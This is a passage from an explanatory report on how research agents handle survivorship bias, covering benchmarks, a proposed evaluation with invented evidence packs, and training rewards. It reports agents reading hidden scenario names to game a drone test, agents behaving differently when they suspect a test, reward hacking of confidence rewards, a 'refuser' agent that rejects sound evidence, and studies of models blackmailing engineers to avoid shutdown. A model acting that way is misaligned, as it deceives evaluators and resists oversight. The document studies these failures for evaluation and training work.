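The agent also had to decide how to count a developer's day. METR gives the example of someone who codes with AI for four hours at 4 times the normal speed and spends the other four in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so METR puts the overall speed-up at 2.5 times. But if the developer's job was originally four hours of coding and four of meetings, AI would cut it from eight hours to five, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. The first figure is higher because the developer fills the time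 saved with more coding, which may or may not be useful.

The agent had no formula for how much to adjust for the developers and tasks missing from METR's follow-up. The direction of the adjustment was clear, but the change from 6% to about 20% in the reanalysis came entirely from assumptions. The agent also had to decide how much to discount self-reports, since people overestimated their gains in one trial and underestimated them in another.

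The most uncertain step was extrapolating from the tools of early 2026 to those of December. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects with each generation of tools, which supports a higher estimate but doesn't show how much higher. Another careful agent might put the range at 15–70%. The manager can't easily settle this with a quick test on her own team, because even METR's 246 tasks left a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

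## Building a test of sceptical synthesis

Nobody can yet mark the answer about coding tools right or wrong, because nobody knows how much the tools of December 2026 speed up the manager's developers. To find out whether an agent handles success stories well, the agent's developer needs questions with known answers and a report-scoring method that detects missing evidence.

A report for the would-be seller could count the 29 forum posts correctly, cite them all accurately, and still wrongly conclude that most people make a profit from the side business, when only 100 of the 1,000 sellers did. Most current tests could let this report pass.

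### What current tests score

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, set 100 research tasks that experts in 22 fields had written. To score quality, a language model writes criteria for each task under four headings (comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability) and grades the report alongside a reference report. If $S$ is the report's grade and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's, the final score is

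$$100\times\frac{S}{S+S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A score of 50 therefore means the report is as good as the reference. To score citations, a model pairs each statement with the page it cites and judges whether the page supports it. In 2025, Gemini's research agent had the highest quality score, 48.9, and 81% of its citations were accurate. Perplexity's agent had more accurate citations (90%) but scored only 42.3 for quality.

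The report on the side business could get full marks for its citations, but its quality score would depend on whether the judge checked that it accounted for sellers who never posted. The reference reports came from Gemini's research agent, and a reference that left out the same sellers would not expose the error. *DeepResearch Bench* also judges only the finished report, which reveals little about how well the agent searched, as *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) points out.

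Accurate citation doesn't require finding the right sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) gave a small agent either the pages it had retrieved itself or the correct sources. When the agent received 1,500 characters of each source, the sources supported 58% of its cited claims in both cases.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test with 50 tasks and 101 fixed scoring items. Its software also checks claims that have no citation, by finding the earlier sentences each claim depends on and checking the claim against their sources. Five research agents averaged between 6.0 and 6.5 out of 10. They did well on format but scored only 4.2 to 4.8 for fulfilling the request. Scope was a particularly weak area, because reports often didn't state what they left out and what they assumed. The report on the side business should lose marks there, but scope is only one of 25 areas.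 The source check can't find the missing sellers either, because it looks only at pages that the report cites.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, check claims against the wider literature, since a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They sort errors by the stage at which they arise:

- Collection errors include invented references and irrelevant sources.
- Analysis errors include reversing cause and effect or merging separate facts into a misleading claim.
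- Generalization errors include dropping a qualifier or extending a finding too far.

Specialists with PhD-level training judged claims from reports in their own fields, including hidden claims with known answers. They were right about 60.8% of the hidden claims at first, and 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing the verdicts and evidence of AI verifiers. The researchers' verifier scored 83.4% on the full test set, compared with 69.1% for the best alternative.

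*DeepFact* has the best chance of catching the report on the side business, because its verifier could find a regulator's count of all sellers. Without such a count, the verifier might correctly label the claim inconclusive, but it couldn't estimate how far off the 69% was.

Its hidden claims also show why accuracy alone is a poor measure of scepticism. Of the 143 claims, 120 contained planted errors. If the score depended only on correctly judging whether each claim was supported, someone who rejected every claim would get 84%, well above the unaided specialists.

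### When models won't commit

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite fault. Each of its 3,602 questions comes with two to four abstracts of medical papers. Reviewers confirmed whether the findings agreed, only appeared to conflict because the studies had different conditions, really conflicted, or didn't answer the question.

The four commercially served models usually did well on questions without a real conflict. On the 780 questions with a real conflict, the eight models agreed with the reviewers' conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time. In 69% of these failures, the model didn't commit to a main conclusion.

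The researchers got those results after telling the models what kind of evidence they had and how to handle it. Compared with no guidance, these instructions raised the share of answers to real conflicts that met the rules for a good answer by 10 points, but agreement with the reviewers rose by only 0.9 points. A test that rewards the form of a careful answer could therefore show a large improvement when the model's judgement had barely changed.

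The low scores partly reflect how the researchers ran the test. They turned reasoning off or set it to a minimum for several models. The answer key is also debatable, although reviewers kept only conflicts where they thought one conclusion was clearly better supported. In 42% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's failures, the model chose a different conclusion that one of the abstracts supported.

None of the four categories covers evidence that agrees because the failures are missing. Six glowing testimonials would count as agreeing findings, so the expected response would be to combine them.

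### An agent that reports its confidence

Another way to warn readers is to attach a confidence score to each claim. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) presents an agent that updates such a score as it thinks, searches and reads. The score reflects how consistently and sufficiently the evidence supports the agent's current conclusion. On a search benchmark, the agent's calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.34, where zero is perfect. Claude 4 Sonnet's was 0.36. The agent's reports ranked 12th among 20 systems on *DeepResearch Bench*.

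In one example, the agent researched the investment philosophies of Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. After a search, its confidence about Duan's principles was 3. It rose to 8 after the agent opened a page containing a single sentence, which listed his rules as not shorting stocks, not borrowing money and not touching what you don't understand.

A high score is reasonable for the claim that these are Duan's rules. It doesn't mean that the rules work, because the agent had read nothing about people who followed them and lost money. A reader could easily confuse the two claims. Since agreement between sources raises the score, a vendor's carefully chosen testimonials would probably raise it too.

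The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026) found that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source. Even one that did would miss the 971 silent sellers. The error categories in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* cover agents that ignore contradictions or rely too much on early sources, but not agents that don't notice when failures are missing from the evidence.

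### Designing drones from the survivors

The closest existing test is *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a game that asked 30 models to design drones that would survive dangerous missions. The task resembles the best-known story about survivorship bias, in which the statistician Abraham Wald studied bombers that had returned from missions during the Second World War. The holes in those planes showed where a bomber could be hit and still get home, so the other areas needed armour.

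In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Drones with broken antennas therefore survive more often, and agents see damage only on survivors. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes the drone easier to detect. Each agent could test its ideas on 200 drones before submitting a final design.

The agents' designs had an average survival rate of 63.8% with selection bias and 72.5% when balanced sampling removed it. Across all scenarios, the best model reached 68.0%, while the best possible designs would have reached 78% to 85%. Only 5–7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning, so trial and error probably produced many of the successful designs.

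The game shows that selection bias can hurt an agent's decisions even when the agent can run experiments. But the would-be seller's agent can't send 200 people into the business to see what happens, so it has to work out from documents who is missing.

### A proposed test with three evidence packs

The following test is a proposal that nobody has run. It uses an invented business with 1,000 sellers, of whom 100 made a profit in their first year. The agent receives one of three sets of documents, or evidence packs:

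- **Complete evidence:** a register of all 1,000 sellers and their outcomes.
- **Posts alone:** the 29 forum posts, 20 from sellers who made a profit and 9 from sellers who didn't. The forum's rules reveal that moderators delete complaints and that the company pays sellers to recruit.
- **Posts with the reporting ratio:** the same posts and rules, with an audit showing that profitable sellers were 20 times as likely to post.

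The agent must write a short report on what share of sellers made a profit, including a range that it is 95% sure contains the answer. The table shows how three imagined agents would respond.

| Evidence pack | Repeater | Refuser | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence | 10% | No answer | 10% |
| Posts alone | 69% (51–83%) | No answer | 4–31%, because the forum favors success stories |
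| Posts with the ratio | 69% (51–83%) | No answer | 10% (5–19%) |

The repeater reports whatever share it sees. It is right about the register, so it would get full marks on a test with only complete evidence. The refuser always replies that the evidence is insufficient, which is too cautious for two of the packs. The careful agent gives a definite answer when the evidence allows one, and otherwise gives a range and explains why.

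### Four measures

#### Error in the estimate

The repeater's estimate is wrong by 59 percentage points on both forum packs. Scoring a range requires a rule that rewards precision but punishes false confidence. A standard one for a 95% range from $l$ to $u$ is

$$\text{error}=(u-l)+40d$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the true share to the nearest end of the range, or zero if the true share is within the range. With a multiplier of 40 (2 divided by 0.05), an agent gets the best average score by giving its honest 95% range.

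The repeater's range is 32 points wide and misses the truth by 41 points, so its error is 32 + 40 × 41 = 1,672 on each forum pack. The careful agent's errors are 0, 27 and 14. A refusal can count as a range from 0% to 100%, which gives an error of 100.

#### Change in trust

After the agent submits its report, the tester asks the agent how likely the share in the documents is to be within ten points of the share among all sellers. The register's share is certain to be within that range, while the forum posts' share is outside it. The tester measures discernment by subtracting the agent's answer for the posts from its answer for the register.

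If the repeater answers 90% both times and the refuser answers 10% both times, both score zero. The careful agent scores 94 points if it answers 99% for the register and 5% for the posts.

#### Specificity of the flag

When the agent has only the posts, its report earns one point for identifying who is missing, one for stating that the visible share is probably too high, and one for giving a reason based on this forum. "Results may not be representative" earns nothing. When the agent has the full register, its report loses a point for warning about missing sellers, because that warning would be false.

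#### Wrongful rejection of sound evidence

The last measure is the share of sound packs for which the agent gives no usable answer. The register pack and the pack of posts with the reporting ratio are both sound. Without this measure, an agent could score well by distrusting everything, as it could have in the SearchGEO tests.

| Measure | Repeater | Refuser | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (lower is better) | 1,115 | 100 | 14 |
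| Change in trust (higher is better) | 0 points | 0 points | 94 points |
| Specificity of the flag | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sound packs rejected | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The results should stay separate, because an average could hide a serious fault. The refuser has a much smaller error than the repeater but is useless to someone with good evidence. Xiao and Yu recorded refusals separately in their tests of how the order of search results affects answers. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 3%. GLM-5 also appeared less sensitive to order (8 points against 26), but it chose so rarely that it had few chances to choose wrongly.

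### Varying the world

An agent could pass the basic test by always guessing 10%, so the test needs many invented worlds with different base rates. The best estimate from the same 29 posts is 10% if profitable sellers were 20 times as likely to post as unprofitable ones (a reporting ratio of 20), but 92% if unprofitable sellers were five times as likely to post.

Some worlds should have a high success rate. If a register shows that 690 of 1,000 sellers made a profit, the agent should report 69% without hedging. Comparing how the agent treats the register and the forum posts shows whether it distrusts the forum or high numbers in general.

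The test should also vary the number of posts. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models positive and negative statements about two groups. Models tended to prefer a group with 16 positive and 8 negative statements to one with 9 and 4, although the smaller group had a slightly higher positive rate. When both groups had the same number of statements, models usually chose the one with the higher rate. Replacing 29 posts with 290 in the same proportions shouldn't make an agent trust the forum more.

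With 200 worlds, a tester could estimate to within about 3 percentage points how often an agent's 95% ranges contain the truth. The tester would have to draw the reporting ratios from a plausible range, such as 5 to 50 for a forum that favors success stories. If most ratios were far more extreme, even a sensible agent would look overconfident.

A later version should make the agent find the documents with a search tool and place the register several pages into the results. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, order mattered much more when agents had to search than when they received all the evidence. An agent could therefore pass the basic test and still fail to find the register. Logging the agent's searches and the pages it opened would show whether it failed to find the evidence or failed to use it.

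### How the test could go wrong

#### Judges that reward any caveat

A program can score the estimates, but a person or language model has to grade the flags. Han and colleagues found that detailed criteria alone barely improved model judges' agreement with experts. The average correlation with expert ratings was 0.63 for a simple overall judgement, 0.64 with detailed criteria, and 0.73 when experts had also written guidance for each task. The judge in the proposed test should therefore know who is missing from each pack and which way their absence biases the evidence.

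Judges can also have different standards. On a sample of 144 answers about real conflicts, Zhang and colleagues' main judge passed 10% for following the rules, while a second judge passed 19%. Before using a judge, the tester should give it a stock disclaimer, a detailed flag that gets the direction of the bias wrong, and a good flag that never uses the term "survivorship bias", and check that only the last gets full marks.

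*CausalGame* already gives no credit for "vague or generic caveats". But in its antenna scenarios, the average reflection score fell from 0.50 among the worst designs to 0.09 among the best, largely because successful agents had few failures to discuss. A judge that requires every report to describe a weakness will penalize agents with none to report.

#### Models that know the textbook example

Most models can probably explain Wald's bombers but may still miss the same problem in a forum. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions where an eye-catching detail distracts from a basic problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in only 54.8% of cases. Models often went along with the question even after noticing the problem.

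The test should therefore give no credit to a model that explains survivorship bias but still estimates 69%. Using invented businesses prevents a model from recalling the answer, and varying the settings makes the pattern harder to recognize. One pack could be about a diet, another about accounting software and a third about learning the violin. None should mention survivors, bombers or missing data unless a real source would.

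#### Questions drawn only from survivors

A benchmark can have survivorship bias too. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2% discussed survivorship bias. Developers who generate questions from the news tend to miss companies that failed quietly, because those companies receive less coverage.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about surviving companies correctly but only 40% of those about failed ones. If 30% of companies failed, its true accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. It would score 90% on a benchmark built only from companies that still exist.

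Collecting questions from user complaints causes the opposite problem, because it overrepresents the agent's mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such samples can give biased results unless the evaluator accounts for how they were collected. The simplest solution is to list all eligible questions and choose from them at random.

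#### Behavior that changes under test

Agents can also learn what a test is about from details its designers forgot to hide. In the drone game, some agents found the name of the hidden scenario through the game's software. Survival averaged 18.5 points higher in those trials than in trials run after the researchers removed the name. The stronger models generally mentioned the name more often in their reports. A file called "survivorship_pack_2" would similarly reveal that a test is about survivorship bias.

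An agent that suspects a test may also check its evidence more carefully than it would for a real user. To make the test harder to spot, the tester can mix the packs with ordinary research requests and ask about trust only after the report is final. The tester can also tell the agent, in a random half of runs, that it is being tested on how it handles evidence. If its flags are much better in those runs, its usual reports to users may be worse than its test scores suggest.

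### A field check with real questions

Invented packs have exact answers but are tidier than real forums. A second test could use questions that cohort studies later settled. A cohort study recruits people at the start, for example when they begin a diet or open a shop, and follows them whether they succeed or fail. The agent would answer using only the stories and other pages available before the results came out, and the tester would compare its estimate with the share of the cohort that succeeded.

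Lee's proposed experiment with clinical trials has a similar structure, because a registry lists trials before anyone knows the outcome. The tester should likewise choose cohort studies from a list made when the studies began. If the tester instead searches for published studies with clear results, the field check will have a selection effect of its own.

The agent may already know the answers to old questions. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance* notes that models sometimes know about events that happened after their official knowledge cutoff. Filtering search results by date doesn't solve the problem, since pages can change while keeping their original publication date. A search limited to documents from before 2020 can return material shaped by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Archived copies of pages are safer. The safest method is to question the agent about studies that are still running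 and store its answers until the results appear, although developers may have replaced the agent by then.

Cohort studies also lose track of people, so the tester should mark an estimate as wrong only if it would be wrong whatever happened to the missing people.

Fifty questions would be enough to reveal a strong bias. If an agent did not tend to overestimate success, about 25 of its 50 estimates would be too high, give or take 7. An agent that guessed too high 40 times would clearly be giving success stories too much weight, at least on questions like these. If that agent had done well on the invented packs, the tester should trust the field check and look for what was too easy about the packs.

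## Training agents to discount weak evidence without doubting everything

Warnings in an agent's instructions often reduced its trust in good evidence as well as bad, so a developer whose agent believes success stories may have to train the underlying model. After a model learns from a huge amount of text, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, then on choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a high reward.

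### What current training teaches

Pradhan and Goley ran their workplace chats on versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from four points in this process. The table shows how much further the model's estimate moved toward the analyst's number when the method was suitable instead of unsuitable, and when the statistics were valid instead of impossible. A difference of 1 would equal the whole gap between the analyst's number and that of the other sources.

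| Training stage | Suitable over unsuitable method | Valid over impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Choices between answers | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning (version 3.0) | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning (version 3.1) | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at discounting unsuitable methods but did almost nothing to make it check numbers. The analyst had more influence when describing a plausible method with valid statistics than when making a bare claim, and over the four stages this advantage went from 0.61 to 0.50, back to 0.61 and then to 0.67. The full process therefore slightly increased the weight the model gave to analytical style, at least in the one series of models that Pradhan and Goley followed stage by stage.

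Pradhan and Goley suggest that the training material explains why models tend to accept the premises they are given. Statistics in published text are nearly always consistent with each other, so a model rarely sees inconsistent ones. Reinforcement learning typically uses problems with checkable answers, and a model that has to work out when a train arrives gains nothing by doubting the train's stated speed. Pradhan and Goley propose training on problems whose premises are sometimes false.

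### How ratings can reward the wrong style

In the second stage, people or models compare two answers, and the main model learns to write more like the preferred one. Some developers train a "reward model" to predict these choices, then train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OLMo 3 instead learned directly from the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. Pradhan and Goley suspect that these comparisons reward the appearance of rigor. They cite experiments in which a meaningless equation made research look better to non-experts, and irrelevant neuroscience terms made bad explanations more convincing.

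Training can turn a slight preference among raters for precise-sounding answers into a habit of the model. Suppose raters compare "69% of sellers make a profit (95% confidence interval 51–83%)" with "Probably 4–31% of sellers make a profit, but that range is my judgement". One rater in five notices the missing sellers and prefers the second answer. Among the others, 70% prefer the first because it sounds more precise, so the first answer wins 56% of the comparisons. Reinforcement learning with a reward model then pushes the main model towards whichever style scores higher, instead of reproducing the 56–44 split.

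Replacing people with models may not help, since all six models in Pradhan and Goley's study usually named the analyst with impossible statistics as the most credible source. But their own results give little evidence that ratings caused the problem in OLMo, because the model already failed to distinguish valid from impossible statistics before the rating stage, and that stage reduced the influence of a plausible method.

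### Teaching a small model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to fix one fault, the tendency to believe a claim more when its source repeats it. They began with two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The teacher copy stayed unchanged, while the student copy had a small set of extra weights that training could change.

Each training example came in two versions. The plain version $u$ showed two tables that disagreed, each with a named source, and the repeated version $r$ showed one of the tables twice. If $T$ and $S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the two possible answers, training minimized

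$$0.2\,D\big(T(u)\,\|\,S(u)\big)+0.8\,D\big(T(u)\,\|\,S(r)\big)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on plain examples, to preserve its preferences among sources. The second term trains the student to respond to the repeated version as the teacher responds to the plain one. The researchers then trained the student for another 200 steps on the first term alone, to restore more of the original preferences.

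The 1,500 training pairs described only 12 fictional subjects, such as people and products, and named only newspapers and individuals as sources. The test used 361 other subjects, with government agencies and social media users as sources. It also added a prompt telling the model to consider credibility, so the results reflect both the training and the prompt.

When a table with no source appeared twice against a government agency's table, the repetition shifted the original model's answers by 45.9 percentage points. After training, the shift was 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. When the repeated table came from a social media user, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. When neither table was repeated, the model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so it kept 72.5% of that preference.

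This is good evidence that training can stop a model from relying on a bad cue without making it discount all evidence. But the experiment used one small model choosing between two answers, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings. The teacher also limits what the student can learn. If the teacher treats the success rate on a forum as the rate for all sellers, the student will learn to do the same.

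A developer could adapt the method by using 29 forum posts as the plain version and 290 posts in the same proportions as the repeated version. The student would learn that more posts from the same forum don't make the forum more representative. Its estimate would still be too high unless the teacher's estimate for the 29 posts was right, which would require a teacher that already knows the reporting ratio.

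### Grading reports against written criteria

Research agents write long reports that rarely have a single right answer, so developers have begun to reward them for meeting written criteria. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open agent this way. For each training question, a model searched the web and wrote criteria based on what it found. The agent then wrote several reports, and a judge model gave each one a mark $J_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, the score is

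$$\frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}$$

A criterion with a negative weight penalizes a fault. For the forum question, a developer might give 2 points for answering the question, 2 for identifying who is missing and 1 for stating the direction of the bias, and subtract 2 for treating the posts as representative. A report that answers "69% of sellers make a profit" would score (2 − 2)/5 = 0, and one that earns all the positive points without the penalty would score 5/5 = 1.

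The criteria also change during training. At each step, a model compares the agent's latest reports and writes new criteria for the strengths and faults it finds. For example, it can add a penalty if the agent starts copying passages word for word to make its citations look accurate.

The agent averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks after fine-tuning on example reports, and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. Specific grading criteria helped more than general ones. In a shorter experiment that started from an average of 54.7, the agent reached 54.8 with one general set of grading instructions for all questions, 55.6 with criteria written without a search, and 56.7 with criteria based on a search. A general criterion such as "discusses limitations" would therefore probably teach an agent little about missing failures.

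These benchmarks don't show whether the agent's evidence supports its conclusions. When Singha Roy and colleagues tested DR Tulu, it materially overstated 59–69% of its conclusions. They didn't test the version from before reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether the training reduced or increased the problem. Shao and colleagues warn that systems like theirs can amplify selective citation and biased synthesis.

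Their method could easily miss survivorship bias. The criteria come from search results and from the agent's own reports, and failures may be missing from both. Even if a model proposed a criterion about the missing sellers, the software might discard it, because it saves effort by dropping new criteria on which all the reports get the same mark. If no report mentions the missing sellers, every report gets zero and the software drops the criterion.

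The developer can avoid this by adding the criterion to the fixed set that the software keeps throughout training. The agent also needs to see some example reports that meet the criterion before reinforcement learning starts, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen something a model already does at least occasionally.

Besides the criteria, Shao and colleagues rewarded correct format, searching and good citations, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) does the same. An agent could earn all three rewards with a report that accurately cites six success stories. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write criteria that match people's choices between reports. Agents trained on these criteria did better on *DeepResearch Bench* than agents trained on criteria from GPT-5 or on general criteria written by people. But if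 people prefer confident statistics, criteria learned from their choices may reward those too.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Another approach is to have the agent state a probability and reward it for how accurate that probability is. A scoring rule is proper if an agent gets the best average score by stating the probability it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better.

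Suppose 10% of sellers make a profit. After the agent writes its report, the trainer picks one seller at random and asks for the probability $q$ that she made a profit. The outcome is 1 if she did and 0 if she didn't. If $p$ is the true rate, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

| Agent's answer | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 69%, as in the forum posts | 0.44 |
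| 50%, "it could go either way" | 0.25 |
| 10%, the true rate | 0.09 |

The first term on the right, 0.09, arises because the trainer picks a seller at random, and no answer can reduce it. The second term grows as the answer moves away from the true rate. The agent therefore gets the best average score by answering 10%, while answering 50% would give almost three times as much error on average.

If the trainer used the absolute difference instead of its square, the expected error would be 0.18 for the correct answer of 10% and 0.10 for an answer of 0%, so the agent would learn to claim that nobody ever succeeds.

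Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train a model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. Reinforcement learning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. They subtracted the Brier score from this reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

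$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model honestly states $q=p$, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer that has a 30% chance of being right earns 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence in it, which earns 0.

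Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and was also tested on six other datasets. The table gives the model's accuracy and its calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy).

| Training reward | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind of question | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
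|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score lowered accuracy by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. The reward made much more difference than the prompt. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without writing one.

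Models can still exploit these rewards. Damani and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for calibration alone could deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

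Rewarding a research agent for calibrated confidence can miss survivorship bias, depending on what the probability refers to. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* describes one method that has a model attach a confidence score to each sentence and rewards it if the score fits whether the sentence is factually correct. An agent could earn a high reward for stating with near certainty that 20 of the 29 sellers who posted made a profit, which is true but leaves out the other 971 sellers. Asking for the probability that a seller picked from all 1,000 made a profit requires the agent to account for them.

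### Why training needs good evidence too

If every training case relied on a forum that exaggerates success, an agent could get the best possible score by lowering every number it sees. It would then also lower the numbers in a regulator's complete count. Training cases therefore have to include sound evidence, so that the agent's score drops when it doubts without good reason.

Suppose that in half the cases the evidence is a forum where 69% of posts report a profit but only 10% of sellers made one. In the other half, it is a complete register showing that 69% of sellers made a profit. The table gives the expected squared error for four ways of answering.

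| Agent's answers | Forum | Register | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 69% | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Always 10% | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Always 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 10% for the forum, 69% for the register | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

On the forums alone, the agent that always answers 10% does as well as the one that examines the evidence. When the registers are added, the 10% agent's average becomes as bad as that of the agent that believes everything. An agent that can't tell forum evidence from register evidence does best by answering halfway between the right answers for each, which looks balanced but is wrong in both cases. Only an agent that checks where the 69% came from can reach 0.15.

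The success rates in the registers should also vary, and some should be low, or the agent might learn to associate the word "register" with 69%. Some forums should exaggerate failure, as a complaints board may do.

Damani and colleagues used a similar mixture. A third of their training questions came with both of the paragraphs the model needed, a third with only one, and a third with neither. A model that always expressed low confidence would have lost reward on the questions that came with both.

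When failures are missing, however, an agent needs to correct its estimate as well as lower its confidence. Missing unsuccessful sellers make the visible success rate too high, whereas a missing paragraph only leaves the model with less information. An agent that answers "69%, with low confidence" hasn't corrected the rate. The reward should therefore score the estimate itself, as in the question about a randomly chosen seller.

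### Where the true rates could come from

These rewards require cases where the trainer knows how everyone did, and success stories don't include that information. Such cases could come from at least three sources, each of which would teach an agent something slightly different.

#### Simulated worlds

A program can generate 1,000 fictional sellers, determine which ones make a profit and which ones post, and have a language model write the posts. The trainer then knows every outcome and can produce as many cases as needed. The trainer could make the evidence packs proposed for testing the same way, as long as the test cases are kept out of training.

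Knowing every outcome also makes training more efficient. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is suited to cases where only the result of the chosen action is visible. If the correct label is known, as in the paper's synthetic data, the developer can apply the scoring rule directly and reach the same optimum with less noise. In a simulated world, the trainer could score the estimate against all 1,000 sellers instead of one.

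The agent may learn the designer's assumptions. Suppose that in most of the simulated worlds, successful sellers are about 20 times as likely to post as unsuccessful ones. The agent will learn to estimate a success rate of about 10% when 20 out of 29 posts report success. On a real forum where successful sellers are only twice as likely to post, the true rate would be 53%, so the agent's estimate would be far too low. The documents in each world should therefore contain clues to this ratio, such as rules about complaints or payments for testimonials, so that the agent has to look for them.

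#### Registries

A trainer could pick a group from a trial registry or company register, give the agent the success stories about that group, and score its estimate against the full list. This would expose the agent to the oddities of real forums and marketing.

But a register may not record the outcomes people ask about. A company register can show that a shop is still open without showing whether it makes money. The model may also have memorized how well-known firms did, in which case it would earn a reward without learning to judge the evidence. The trainer should choose firms at random from the whole register, as with test questions.

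#### Questions resolved later

The trainer can also ask questions about the future, such as how many of the 40 sellers who joined in January will still be selling in December. The model can't have memorized the answers, because they don't exist yet. Some developers already train models to predict news events, and Sarfati and colleagues studied a small one.

One drawback is that a question about first-year profits takes a year to settle. Selection bias can also return. If 16 of the 40 sellers report how they did and the trainer drops the other 24, the model will learn the success rate of sellers who report back. The trainer therefore needs to follow up with all 40, or account for those who can't be found.

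### Whether the skill would carry over to new topics

An agent trained to discount weak evidence about side businesses might still believe a software vendor's case studies. Results on confidence suggest that this skill carries over in part. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, about half that of the original model but seven times its own error on familiar questions. Learning to spot a bad confidence interval also may not help a model spot a bad p-value, since Pradhan and Goley's probes could often detect a false statistic within one topic but failed on another topic when several sources were present.

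The most detailed evidence on carry-over concerns ethics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different kinds of text and then tested how often it misbehaved.

| Training text | Amount | Misbehavior in the test |
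|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with better reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Showing the model what to do helped much less than also showing it why. The training text least like the test was advice to people facing dilemmas, whereas in the test the model faced the dilemma itself. This advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas similar to those in the test, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehavior was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's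 constitution.

Choosing training examples by their score from the reward model Anthropic used in preference training worked worse than checking directly whether the model in each example had behaved well. A developer who wants an agent to notice missing failures should likewise select examples in which the agent does this, and not rely on a general quality score.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

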